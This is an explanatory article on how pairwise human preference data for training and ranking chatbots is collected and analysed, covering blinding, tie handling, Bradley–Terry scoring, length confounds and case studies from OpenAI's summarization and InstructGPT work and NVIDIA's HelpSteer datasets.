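# Collecting pairwise preference data on style and helpfulness, with ties, rubric dimensions and proxy features such as length

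## What a blind pairwise comparison records

Pairwise preference data record which of two AI answers to the same prompt a person judged better. Each record, or pairwise comparison, holds the prompt, both answers and the judgement. In a blind comparison the person does not know which model wrote which answer.

Developers ask for comparisons because nobody can write down a test of success for much of what people want from a chatbot. A program can check a sum or run code, but it can't settle which of two condolence letters is kinder. People usually can, even if they couldn't have written either letter. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on training with human feedback, Lambert says a core intuition for why the method works is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

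Developers use the records to train reward models, which give any answer a numerical score, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ranking sites use the same kind of record to order models. The best known is Arena, launched as Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers. According to MIT's *Study* (2026), a news article about such rankings, firms often rely on them to choose among hundreds of models, although removing a tiny fraction of the votes can change which models rank highest. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of the course accompanying his book that Arena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within about eight months of launching paid testing for companies.

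*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and unusually well-documented collection by the AI company Anthropic. Paid crowdworkers chatted with a model about any task that could be done in text. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. A conversation yielded about four comparisons, and the helpfulness data contained roughly 118,000. Most later collections are harder to inspect. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released both the full human preference data and the methods behind it.

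### Three choices behind every dataset

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the making of a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities:

Pr(prompt, answers, label) = Pr(prompt) × Pr(answers | prompt) × Pr(label | answers, prompt)

The vertical bar means "given". Someone draws a prompt from a population of prompts, one or more models produce two answers to it, and a person who has seen the prompt and both answers gives a label. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the same split and treats the label as the toss of a weighted coin. This is useful because the same pair can get opposite labels on different days or from different people. Whoever collects the data decides all three factors, knowingly or not, and a mistake in one does not show up in the others.

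The prompts that matter are deployment prompts, the requests real users send to the system that the data are meant to improve or rank. Paid workers who invent requests all day may write different kinds. Bai and colleagues discouraged repetition, and they suspect that this led their most experienced workers to drift towards esoteric conversations. Votes on esoteric prompts are weak evidence of how people want an ordinary email rewritten.

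Collecting votes from real users raises a different problem, because the person who writes the prompt usually judges the answers too. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) recommend assigning prompts and answers at random across a representative population. To simulate what happens otherwise, they altered Anthropic's data so that labellers who cared about helpfulness judged only requests for help, and labellers who cared about harmlessness judged only attempts to provoke the model. Reward models trained on these votes predicted well on familiar combinations of labeller and prompt. On unfamiliar ones, such as a helpfulness judge looking at a provocation, their accuracy fell just below 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Random allocation also has drawbacks. A stranger to the request has to guess what the asker wanted, and Lambert points out that conversations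 of several turns become impractical when the writer of the prompts cannot also choose the replies.

The second factor, how the answers are generated, limits what votes can reveal. If both answers in every pair use bullet points, no number of votes will show whether people like bullet points. Movva and colleagues call the features that do vary within pairs a dataset's measurable preferences. They compare two datasets whose annotators were given the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's collectors sampled answers independently from 21 models, and the answers differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment's collectors asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and the answers differed in content but had a fairly constant style. A developer can therefore learn a good deal about refusals from PRISM, and about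 whether people want budget or luxury recommendations from Community Alignment.

For training, the answers should also be "on-policy". In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model under training, and strictly on-policy data comes from its most recent version. Lambert describes a looser usage for preference data, where answers from the current family of models are enough. Models write differently, and a reward model is least reliable on writing unlike its training data. For example, the reward models trained by Bai and colleagues scored a fluent, subtly wrong account of US presidential elections much higher than an honest "I don't know". This may be because people had written both texts, while the training data contained only model output. In the last phase of collection, the team gave its workers new models roughly every week, which added high-quality answers that the earlier data lacked.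 Lambert says that the need for on-policy data is not well documented, and the case for it rests more on practice than on published tests. For a ranking, the answers have to come from the models being ranked.

The label depends on who gives it and what they think the question is. Anthropic's workers picked the more helpful reply in one task and the more harmful reply in another, so the same click had opposite meanings. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful, but found that the workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. The researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and some from honest differences of opinion, but the figure alone doesn't show how much comes from each. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction, warns against treating preference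 labels as ground truth because people give them under time pressure and ambiguous instructions, and may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong.

A win also shows only that the judge preferred one answer to the other, so a flawed answer can win. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large multilingual evaluation, human judges picked a winner in 53% of the pairs where they judged that both answers contained fabrications.

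### From votes to scores

A pile of votes becomes a set of scores by way of the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is A's score minus B's score

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A score gap of 1 predicts a 73% win rate for the higher-scoring answer, a gap of 2 predicts 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. To train a reward model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. The penalty for each vote is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the winner. This penalty is 0.31 if the model scored the winner 1 point higher than the loser and 1.31 if it scored the winner 1 point lower, so training makes larger corrections on pairs that the model ranks incorrectly.

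The prediction depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it, so a score of 4 on one prompt can't be compared with a score of 4 on another. In a ranking of models, each model has a score instead of each answer, but the arithmetic is the same. A gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 points on the Elo scale used in chess.

Bai and colleagues checked the formula's predictions against votes held out of training. Reward models trained on helpfulness data alone were very well calibrated. When the score gap implied a 73% chance of winning, the higher-scoring answer won about that often. Adding the harmlessness data made the models slightly under-confident. This is good evidence that the scores predict crowdworkers' votes on similar answers, but it doesn't show why the workers voted as they did. According to Lambert, the single score reflects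 honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the design of the page.

### What the answer scale keeps

The label in the formula is binary, but the interface can offer annotators more than two choices. Many collections use an ordered scale to record preference strength, meaning how much better the chosen answer was. Lambert shows two common scales, one with five points and a tie in the middle, and one with eight points and no tie. A tie is a judgement that neither answer is better.

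| Scale | What the judge can record | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | A or B | How much better the winner was; a hair's breadth and a rout look alike |
| Five points with a tie | A much better, A better, tie, B better, B much better | A slight lean, if the judge settles for the tie; whether a tie meant two good answers or two bad ones |
| Eight points without a tie | Four strengths of preference on each side | True indifference, since every judge has to lean one way |

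Anthropic's instructions told workers to press a button near the middle of an eight-level scale when two replies were equally helpful or unhelpful. Bai and colleagues then dropped every comparison at the weakest strength and treated the rest as plain wins of equal weight, which reduced the eight levels to two. This suits the standard formula, which doesn't allow ties (tie-aware versions exist), but it can change the win rate. Suppose that of 100 comparisons, 50 clearly favor A, 20 clearly favor B, and 30 are too close to call. A wins 71% of the time if the close ones are dropped, and 65% if they are split evenly. A team can reverse this choice later only if it has kept the original button presses.

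### Hiding the model and shuffling the order

Blinding means hiding from the judge which model wrote which answer and randomising the left-right order. Hiding names matters because they can sway the judge. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had 556 people compare passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in English translation, with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles, and choose the better match to each style. Judges chose the AI text 55.3% of the time when the passages were labelled only "A" and "B", 47.8% when the authorship labels were correct, and 61.5% when they were swapped. The texts were the same, so the labels alone moved the vote by up to 13.7 percentage points.

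That experiment compared a human with a machine on literary style, so its numbers should not be applied to comparisons between two chatbots. Morabito et al. (2026) studied a closer case, but collected ratings instead of comparisons. Each of their 162 participants worked with one model after seeing a landing page that described its abilities accurately, overstated them or understated them. Participants who saw the overstated description rated the model more favourably but did no better at the tasks.

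Order matters less, at least for human judges. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, shows a 5.1% difference in preference by position. One suggested cause is that the answer people read last leaves a stronger impression. *PARIKSHA* tested for the effect by repeating 10% of its pairs with the two answers swapped, and found that its human judges were over 90% consistent on average. Randomizing the order spreads any position bias evenly across models, although individual votes can still be biased. Recording each answer's position lets an analyst measure the bias that remains.

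Some clues remain even after blinding. A regular user may recognise a model by its phrasing. Lambert notes that people can think a model is less intelligent if it replies too fast, so the page has to hide speed as well as names.

### When the longer answer wins

Blinding does not control for features of the answers themselves. A proxy feature is a surface property, such as length or bullet points, that predicts votes but is not the quality one wants to measure. A confounder is a third factor that affects both a feature and the vote, so the two can be correlated even if neither causes the other.

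Suppose, with invented numbers, that people judge 100 pairs and the longer answer wins 70. In 60 of the pairs the longer answer is also more complete, and it wins 50 of these. In the other 40 the answers are equally complete, and the longer one wins 20, exactly half. Length predicts the vote fairly well across all 100 pairs, but on these figures voters care about completeness rather than length, and more complete answers tend to be longer. Completeness is the confounder, and length is the proxy feature. A reward model trained on the 100 votes might learn to score longer answers higher, and a chatbot trained on its scores might learn to pad its answers.

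A user's expertise can also be a confounder, because it can affect both the kind of answer they get and how they vote. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about niche topics, get long answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other users would.

The example with the 100 pairs works only because 40 of them matched on completeness. Real data may offer few such pairs, since answers that are both complete and short are rare. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much this sort of overlap matters. They generated votes from a known rule, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in the training data. On new pairs of the same kind, accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% with no correlation to 67.6% with a correlation of 0.9. On pairs where the correlation was reversed,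 it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. An ordinary test on held-out data would have missed most of this damage. The correlation in the public dataset they started from was 0.63.

A preference for long or formatted answers may be legitimate. Movva and colleagues find that on Arena an answer with headings, lists and bold type wins about 19 percentage points more often, with length held constant. They cannot tell whether the formatting causes the votes, but note that a model can learn to imitate it either way. Voters may mistake tidy layout for good thinking, or they may find headings easier to read, in which case the votes record a real preference that the chatbot should satisfy. A preference for length is similarly ambiguous, and the right length depends on the task, since a summary should be tighter than a story. Lambert lists verbosity and formatting habits among the biases to mitigate in training,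 which makes sense for padding but not for detail that the user wanted. Statistical corrections such as Arena's style control, which estimates model scores after adjusting for length and formatting, cannot by themselves distinguish padding from useful detail, so an analyst has to find out what the votes measured before correcting them.

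## OpenAI's summary comparisons of 2020

OpenAI paid people to compare short summaries of Reddit posts for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The paper's long appendix documents the work, including the wording of the instructions. The team wanted to avoid repeating a failure from an earlier OpenAI project, in which a model trained on human votes wrote summaries that the labellers rated highly but the researchers thought fairly poor.

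### Posts and pairs

The posts came from a public dataset of about 3 million, whose authors had added their own summaries under the heading "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). The team removed duplicates and kept only posts that came from forums a general reader could follow and had author summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is very roughly 18 to 36 words. The narrow range limited the influence of length on the votes and left enough overlap in length between human and model summaries for a later adjustment. About two thirds of the 123,169 remaining posts concerned relationships. Real people wrote the posts, but nobody had asked a model to summarise them, so they were research material rather than deployment prompts in the full sense.

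For each post, the team gathered summaries from the post's author, from models trained to imitate such summaries, and from successive models trained on the votes collected so far. They sent pairs to labellers in large batches, retrained on all the accumulated labels, and sampled new summaries. Stiennon and colleagues say they had no systematic plan for which models to pair and chose what seemed best at the time. The final dataset holds 64,832 comparisons. The paper's breakdown by source adds up to roughly 28,000 comparisons between a model's summary and the post author's own, and nearly 27,000 between two summaries by the same model. The same-model pairs are useful for studying surface features because differences in quality between models can't explain the votes.

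### Hiring and checking the labellers

OpenAI found its labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling firms, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour. The labellers began with paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some pairs, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers. It then answered their questions in a chat room, held office hours, occasionally discussed disagreements on video calls, and fired the weakest performers.

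Labellers read the two summaries before they saw the post and wrote down what they thought each one meant. This exposed ambiguities they would have missed if they had already read the post. They then rated, on a 9-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Confidence differs from strength of preference, since a labeller can be certain that one summary is very slightly better.

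The reward model's training formula used only which summary won, but the confidence grades helped with quality control. For each labeller, the researchers worked out the confidence level above which they expected 80% agreement with their own choices. They used only labels above that level to choose which reward model to keep. Removing the less confident labels from the training data made the model less accurate, even though those labels taught it less than the confident ones did. Leaving out the labellers with poorer agreement didn't help either.

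Most comparisons went to a single labeller, so the team could collect more of them for the same money. To check quality, the team drew 10–20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool. Most batches also included the same type of comparison, between an imitation model's summaries and the original authors' own. The win rate in these comparisons stayed roughly constant over time, whereas a change would probably have meant that the labellers' standards were shifting.

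| Who agreed with whom | On which comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers with researchers | Summaries from one small imitation model | 77% ± 2 |
| Researchers with each other | The same | 73% ± 4 |
| Labellers with researchers | Estimate for the whole training set | 73% ± 3 |
| Labellers with each other | The training set | 72% |
| Researchers with each other | Cases they had discussed | about 95% |

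These figures exclude comparisons where either person expressed indifference, so guessing would give 50%. The difference between 77% and 73% is within the margin of error and is not evidence that labellers were better judges than the researchers. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. On the subset with enough repeat labels, taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

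Researchers agreed on about three quarters of pairs when they judged alone and on 95% after talking, so much of the original disagreement probably came from things that one of them had overlooked. Some of the increase may also come from colleagues giving way to each other, and the paper has no test that would separate the two explanations.

OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, lists close monitoring of agreement and frequent feedback to labellers among its advances on earlier research. The team didn't run the same collection without these measures, so their separate effect is unknown. They were also labour-intensive. The training set took thousands of hours of labellers' time and a good deal of the researchers' own. The researchers' judgement was the standard throughout, so high agreement shows that the labellers had learned OpenAI's idea of a good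 summary, which Reddit's users may or may not share.

### What the separate ratings added

A vote for one summary over another doesn't record what was good about it. In a separate evaluation, labellers therefore scored summaries from 1 to 7 on four rubric dimensions:

- **Coverage:** how much of the post's important information the summary contains.
- **Accuracy:** whether its statements match the post. Any unsupported statement, however small, capped the score at 5.
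- **Coherence:** how easy it is to understand on its own.
- **Overall quality:** how well it represents the post, taking in the other three and anything else that matters.

The models trained on votes beat the imitation models on all four ratings, and by the most on coverage. The larger vote-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the posters' own summaries and 20% for an imitation model of the same size. Coherence was high for every model, so it explained little of the difference between them. Coverage was closely correlated with overall quality across models.

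The overall preference could show that training on votes had worked, but the separate ratings suggest which qualities improved. They also give a reason to worry about length, since a longer summary can cover more of the story. The evidence is correlational and comes from a few models. Labellers who liked a summary overall may also have inflated its coverage rating.

In one post, a woman whose mother had left when she was 14 was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. She feared crying in front of her future mother-in-law and was having trouble with her bridal party. One summary mentioned both the dresses and the bridal party, but claimed that she had doubts about trying dresses on, which she hadn't quite said. The other was accurate but mentioned only the crying and the mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the first and three the second. The vote shows only a near-even split, but separate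 ratings for coverage and accuracy could record the trade-off. OpenAI used such ratings in this project to evaluate finished models. Later schemes, such as NVIDIA's HelpSteer, collected ratings on named dimensions as training data.

### Adjusting for length

The trained models wrote longer summaries than the posts' authors did because labellers chose longer summaries more often, within the 48-token limit. The labellers' instructions may have contributed to this preference. They listed six qualities in rough order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. Conciseness came fifth, so a labeller who followed the list had good reason to favour the fuller summary.

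To estimate how much of the win rate came from length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to the human comparisons. It predicted the winner from which models had written the two summaries and from the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a length term added to the score gap, Δ:

Δ = score of A's model − score of B's model + b × log(length of A / length of B)

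Fitting the formula to the votes gives every model a score and sets b, the weight on length. The researchers then set the log ratio to zero, as if the two summaries were equally long, and calculate the win rate from the model scores alone. In an invented example, b is 1, the score gap is 0.62, and the first summary is 25% longer than the second. The length term adds 0.22, and the first summary's predicted win rate is 70%. With the length term at zero, it is 65%.

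Adjusting for length lowered the trained models' win rate over the human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points. The larger model still won about 65% of the time, which implies roughly 70% before the adjustment. Length accounted for about a third of the trained model's advantage over the imitation model of the same size. The trained model also stayed ahead when the researchers compared summaries at each length separately.

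So length explained some of the improvement but not most of it, and some of the missing 5 points may have come from fuller coverage rather than padding. The paper acknowledges that the right balance between brevity and coverage is partly arbitrary. Arena's style control later applied a similar regression to chatbots.

In three sets of same-model pairs, always picking the longer summary matched the labeller's choice only 54% to 57% of the time. Length was a weak predictor of any single vote, but a small, consistent advantage can accumulate during training. The reward model also favoured length more than people did. When a labeller had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time and the larger reward model scored it higher 66% of the time, according to the appendix. (The main text gives 62.6% for the reward model.) When the improvement made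 the summary longer, both figures were about 89%.

A test on news articles shows that the result can depend on how the adjustment for length is made. Labellers gave the first three sentences copied from an article an average score of 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the news sites' own highlights. The copied sentences were also about 50% longer, at 475 characters against 314. Using a linear regression, the researchers estimated that the copied text would have scored 5.68 at the shorter length, which removes most of the gap.

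That estimate uses the relation between length and quality for the copied text, 0.34 points per 100 characters. For the highlights, the relation is only 0.14 points, so lengthening them to 475 characters would raise their score to about 5.77, well short of 6.23. Both calculations control for length, but they give different estimates of how much of the gap remains. The researchers also reread the 20 comparisons, out of 143, in which labellers had most strongly preferred the copied text. The labellers had sound reasons unrelated to length, since in 13 the highlights had missed a key point and in 10 they had added information that wasn't in the article.

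### From Reddit posts to customer prompts

By 2022 OpenAI had moved from one task to almost any request its customers typed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most of its prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try OpenAI's models. Customers there repeatedly saw a notice that OpenAI might train on what they typed. The team left out requests from customers' finished products, partly because informed consent was easier to get on the Playground. It removed near-duplicates, took at most about 200 prompts from any one customer, and filtered personal information out of the training prompts. It also kept customers whose prompts went into training out of the test set, so familiarity with a customer's habits could not inflate the test results.

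Labellers wrote the initial prompts for the first InstructGPT model themselves, because customers seldom sent plain instructions to the older GPT-3 models, which were built to continue a text. They invented some prompts freely and based others on uses that people had described when applying for access. Customers later supplied about 80% of the 33,207 prompts used to train the reward model. Writing new text made up 45.6% of customer requests and summarising 4.2%, so a dataset made only of summaries would have missed nearly everything these customers wanted. The customers were skewed towards the networks of OpenAI's employees, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted people from a waiting list that had begun with its own staff.

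Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Labellers rated the resulting models slightly below one trained on OpenAI's own human-written examples. This supports matching the training data to the model's intended use, but it doesn't isolate the effect of customer prompts, because labellers wrote the prompts for 11,295 of OpenAI's 12,725 examples and customers wrote only the other 1,430.

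Judging also became harder. Reddit labellers could check a summary against the whole post, but InstructGPT labellers saw a stranger's request without knowing its purpose. They were told to infer the intention and skip requests that were too unclear. To get more out of each request, the team showed labellers four to nine answers at once and asked for a ranking. Nine answers yield 36 pairs, but those pairs are closely related. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all requests into one pool as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, learning the training examples too closely and predicting new ones worse. Keeping all the pairs from one request together in training fixed this.

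### Helpfulness and length in the instructions

OpenAI changed its instructions to labellers over the project, so preferences collected for training and for the final evaluations didn't mean quite the same thing. It told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first on most tasks in the final evaluations. In those evaluations, they could still prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice.

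The instructions printed in the paper are from the final evaluations. They define a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention and helps with the task, and give examples such as using clear language and "not giving overly long or rambling answers". They treat length as one part of helpfulness, with no target or separate rating. Labellers also marked whether an answer met explicit limits in the request, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. It is unclear whether labellers had already received the warning about rambling when they made the training comparisons.

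Labellers following a sensible instruction can still reward the wrong feature. OpenAI told its labellers to favour answers that admitted uncertainty. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT's answer was that there was no way to predict the result accurately, followed by a list of the many factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that labellers had rewarded hedging and that the reward model learned this preference. In 2026 Lambert still cites the InstructGPT instructions as a popular published example, although developers now often buy comparisons from outside firms. He describes a small contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks and the first weeks used for calibration.

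### Agreement among new labellers

About 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT, after a screening test that included ranking answers and spotting sensitive content. To find out whether the model had only learned this group's tastes, OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them, and used none of their labels for training. The original labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time and the new ones 77.3%. The paper doesn't explain why the unscreened group agreed more. The higher figure doesn't show that they were better judges, because people can also agree by relying on the same shortcut.

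The new labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones. The researchers also split the original labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of labellers in their training groups and 69.6% accurate for the group left out. The small drop suggests that the votes reflected more than individual quirks. It is weaker evidence about people outside this workforce, which consisted mostly of paid English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia.

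## HelpSteer's ratings on named dimensions

*HelpSteer* (2023), NVIDIA's first training dataset with a separate rating for each dimension, contains 37,000 samples scored for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A single annotator scored each answer. NVIDIA has since published three more datasets with the same basic design. For these, it first used more annotators per answer, then also had annotators choose between two answers, and finally added specialists in science, programming and languages other than English.

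### Five scores for each answer

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) took over 95% of its prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people voluntarily post their ChatGPT conversations. These are real requests, though people who share their conversations may not be typical users. The team removed code and non-English prompts because it did not expect its annotators, about 1,000 people in the United States hired through Scale AI, to be able to judge them. It then sorted the prompts into roughly 1,000 topics and sampled the topics evenly. This gives variety, but rare topics appear more often in the data than in real use.

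Each prompt had two answers from different sources, mostly NVIDIA's own models. Annotators scored each answer from 0 to 4 on every dimension.

| Dimension | A score of 0 | A score of 4 | Agreement, first and final | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Misses what the user wanted | Fits the spirit of the request completely | 0.47, 0.79 | – |
| Correctness | All wrong, or the task not attempted | Accurate, with nothing necessary missing | 0.47, 0.79 | 0.94 |
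| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout | 0.17, 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | Language a child could follow | Language of an expert in the field | 0.29, 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | As short as it could be | Very long or detailed for the request | 0.34, 0.55 | 0.06 |

The agreement figures are weighted Cohen's kappas, where 0 means the agreement expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Large disagreements count much more than small ones.

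Complexity and verbosity are descriptive ratings, so a high score is neither good nor bad in itself. Annotators rate verbosity relative to what the request called for, so it is not the same as length. One example in the instructions is a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph on a pop song contains religious comments. The answer "No" scores 0 for verbosity and 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence saying the same thing scores 2 and 3. Both answers score 4 for correctness.

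At least three people scored each answer. If their helpfulness scores were more than 2 points apart, two more people scored it, for an average of 3.41 people per answer. NVIDIA kept the scores of the three annotators who agreed most, and dropped the prompt if the helpfulness scores for either answer were still more than 2 points apart. NVIDIA and Scale AI discarded about half of all annotations, and the final dataset has 21,362 scored answers to 10,681 prompts.

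Agreement on helpfulness had already risen from 0.47 to 0.71 before that last filter. Wang and colleagues had clarified unclear points in the instructions, such as whether ratings of coherence should consider earlier turns in the conversation. In the same period, Scale AI had at least two people review every annotation and removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest. We therefore don't know how much the clearer instructions contributed, and removing annotators who disagree raises agreement even when they are right.

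### A choice with no middle option

After scoring two answers, the same annotators chose between them. NVIDIA released these choices in October 2024 as *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators could call either answer slightly better, better or much better, or say that neither was valid. NVIDIA left out an "about the same" option to discourage noncommittal ratings and make annotators look closely at small differences. If two answers seemed otherwise equal, annotators were to pick the shorter one.

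Some annotators wrote that the answers were equal anyway. Ties also reappeared when NVIDIA combined the choices. It coded each choice from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), kept the three closest, and averaged and rounded them. NVIDIA dropped pairs whose three closest choices were more than 2 points apart, which removed 10% of the pairs. For example, if four people chose −3, −1, 2 and 3, the three closest are −1, 2 and 3, which are 4 points apart. Another 22% of pairs came out at 0, as when three people choose −1, −1 and 1, and NVIDIA left these out of training too. Since annotators couldn't record a tie, a 0 means that they leaned in opposite directions, not that any of them judged the answers equal.

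The choices still added information beyond the scores. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators preferred one overall 45.5% of the time, so the five-point scale probably missed some real differences. Some of these preferences may only reflect the rule about choosing the shorter answer.

Filtering raised agreement from 0.49 on the raw choices to 0.88, but much of this increase is automatic, because the filters removed the choices that disagreed. Better evidence for the filters comes from NVIDIA's reward models. Their accuracy on a standard test fell from 93.7% to 92.7% when the team put back the pairs with a wide spread, and to 92.3% when it also used every annotation instead of the closest three. OpenAI's summary team had found the opposite when it removed labels given with low confidence. The two filters differ, since one person can be unsure about a pair on which three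 people would agree.

### What the written reasons add

Annotators also wrote a justification for each choice, averaging about 480 characters. NVIDIA used a language model to classify what these justifications discussed. Helpfulness came up in 77.5% of them, correctness in 61.4%, coherence in 30.3%, verbosity in 23.6% and complexity in 8%. Only 5.9% mentioned tone, such as friendliness or an authoritative manner, which NVIDIA takes as a sign that its instructions had focused annotators on substance.

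That conclusion is too strong. The annotators had just scored the same five qualities and read instructions that ranked the reasons for a choice, so they already had reasons they could cite. Someone who trusted an answer because it sounded authoritative would probably write that it was accurate. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) say more generally, in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, that asking annotators to explain their scores is unlikely to reveal all their biases.

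The justifications didn't help train reward models either. A model that learned to write a justification before naming the better answer scored 88.1% on the same standard test, while one that learned only to name the better answer scored 90.0%. People can still read the justifications to see why a particular pair caused disagreement.

### Training on scores and training on choices

A reward model trained on scores learns by regression to predict the number an annotator gave. The loss is the square of the error, so it is 0.25 if the model predicts 2.5 for an answer that scored 3. The HelpSteer2 models predict all five scores, and a developer chooses weights to combine them. The predictions keep the meaning of the annotators' scale, so a predicted helpfulness of 4 is high on any prompt. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed scale, and those from NVIDIA's best Bradley–Terry model ranged from −33.5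 to 2.65.

The ordinary Bradley–Terry penalty ignores preference strength. NVIDIA tried two versions that use it, with *m* equal to 1, 2 or 3 for slightly better, better and much better:

- **Ordinary:** penalty = −log σ(gap)
- **Margin:** penalty = −log σ(gap − *m*)
- **Scaled:** penalty = −*m* × log σ(gap)

Here the gap is the winner's score minus the loser's, and σ is the Bradley–Terry formula that turns a gap into a probability. Suppose annotators judged one answer much better, and the model scores it 1 point higher. The ordinary penalty is 0.31, the scaled penalty is 0.94 and the margin penalty is 2.13. The margin version penalises this correct ranking heavily because the gap is smaller than 3. If the model instead scores the better answer 3 points lower, the ordinary penalty is 3.05, the scaled penalty is 9.15 and the margin penalty is 6.00. The scaled version therefore penalises the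 model most when it badly misranks a pair on which annotators had a strong preference.

Before this, nobody had compared scores and choices fairly, because the public datasets of each kind used different prompts and answers. NVIDIA had both kinds of label for the same pairs, so it trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on each kind. It tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher.

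| Training data and method | RewardBench accuracy, October 2024 |
|---|---|
| Scores on all five dimensions | 92.4% |
| Helpfulness scores only | 93.0% |
| Choices, ordinary | 91.5% |
| Choices, margin | 91.5% |
| Choices, scaled | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness scores, then choices (scaled) | 93.7% |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1% |

The best model trained on scores and the best trained on choices were 0.3 points apart, which NVIDIA treats as a draw. Training on helpfulness scores first and choices second worked better than training on either alone. The last row adds extrapolation, which pushes the change the second stage made to the model further in the same direction. The resulting model ranked first among more than 140 on 1 October 2024.

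To check that the choices added information the helpfulness scores lacked, the team converted those scores into choices and used them for the second stage instead. Accuracy was 92.9%, no better than with the first stage alone. *HelpSteer2-Preference* therefore makes a reasonable case for collecting both kinds of label, although the gain is about 1 point on one test. NVIDIA also used RewardBench results to pick among saved versions of each model and to set the weights on the five dimensions, so all these figures are probably slightly too high.

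The HelpSteer2 paper suggested that a reward model which learns to predict verbosity separately is less likely to mistake length for quality. When the five predictions were combined for RewardBench, verbosity got a negative weight, −0.4 for the 70-billion-parameter model of the time. But predicting helpfulness alone later worked slightly better, so the extra dimensions did not improve overall accuracy. The argument may still be right, because RewardBench isn't designed to measure length bias.

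### Specialists and harder requests

By 2025 people were asking chatbots for longer programs and using them in more languages, and the earlier annotators could not judge much of this. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) contains 40,476 comparisons, over four times as many as the previous set. General requests make up 46%, programming 22%, other languages 20%, and science and mathematics 12%. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science questions, work experience in software engineering for the code, and fluency for the other languages. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries or regions took part.

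Many of the prompts came from WildChat, a larger and more recent collection of real conversations than ShareGPT. The answers were generated by 17 models. The seven options and the rules for combining three to five choices stayed the same. NVIDIA shortened the justifications to one or two sentences, and this time it released the pairs that averaged 0, though it still didn't train on them.

The instructions now use scales from 1 to 5 and put helpfulness last, as an overall score that reflects the other four. They also tie the choice to that score. An answer can be labelled "slightly better" if its helpfulness is up to 1 point higher, and "much better" only if it is at least 2 points higher. This makes the labels more consistent but the choice less independent of the scores, and that independence was the likely reason for combining the two kinds of label.

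Use of the strength scale differed between the two annotation firms. Scale AI handled the English data, and most of its combined choices clustered around "better" for one side or the other. A firm called Translated handled the other languages, and its combined choices clustered around 0. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI had trained its annotators, perhaps unintentionally, to give stronger judgements, although easier prompts in the other languages could also explain the difference. Because the scaled penalty is multiplied by strength, data from a firm whose annotators give stronger ratings can have more influence on the reward model.

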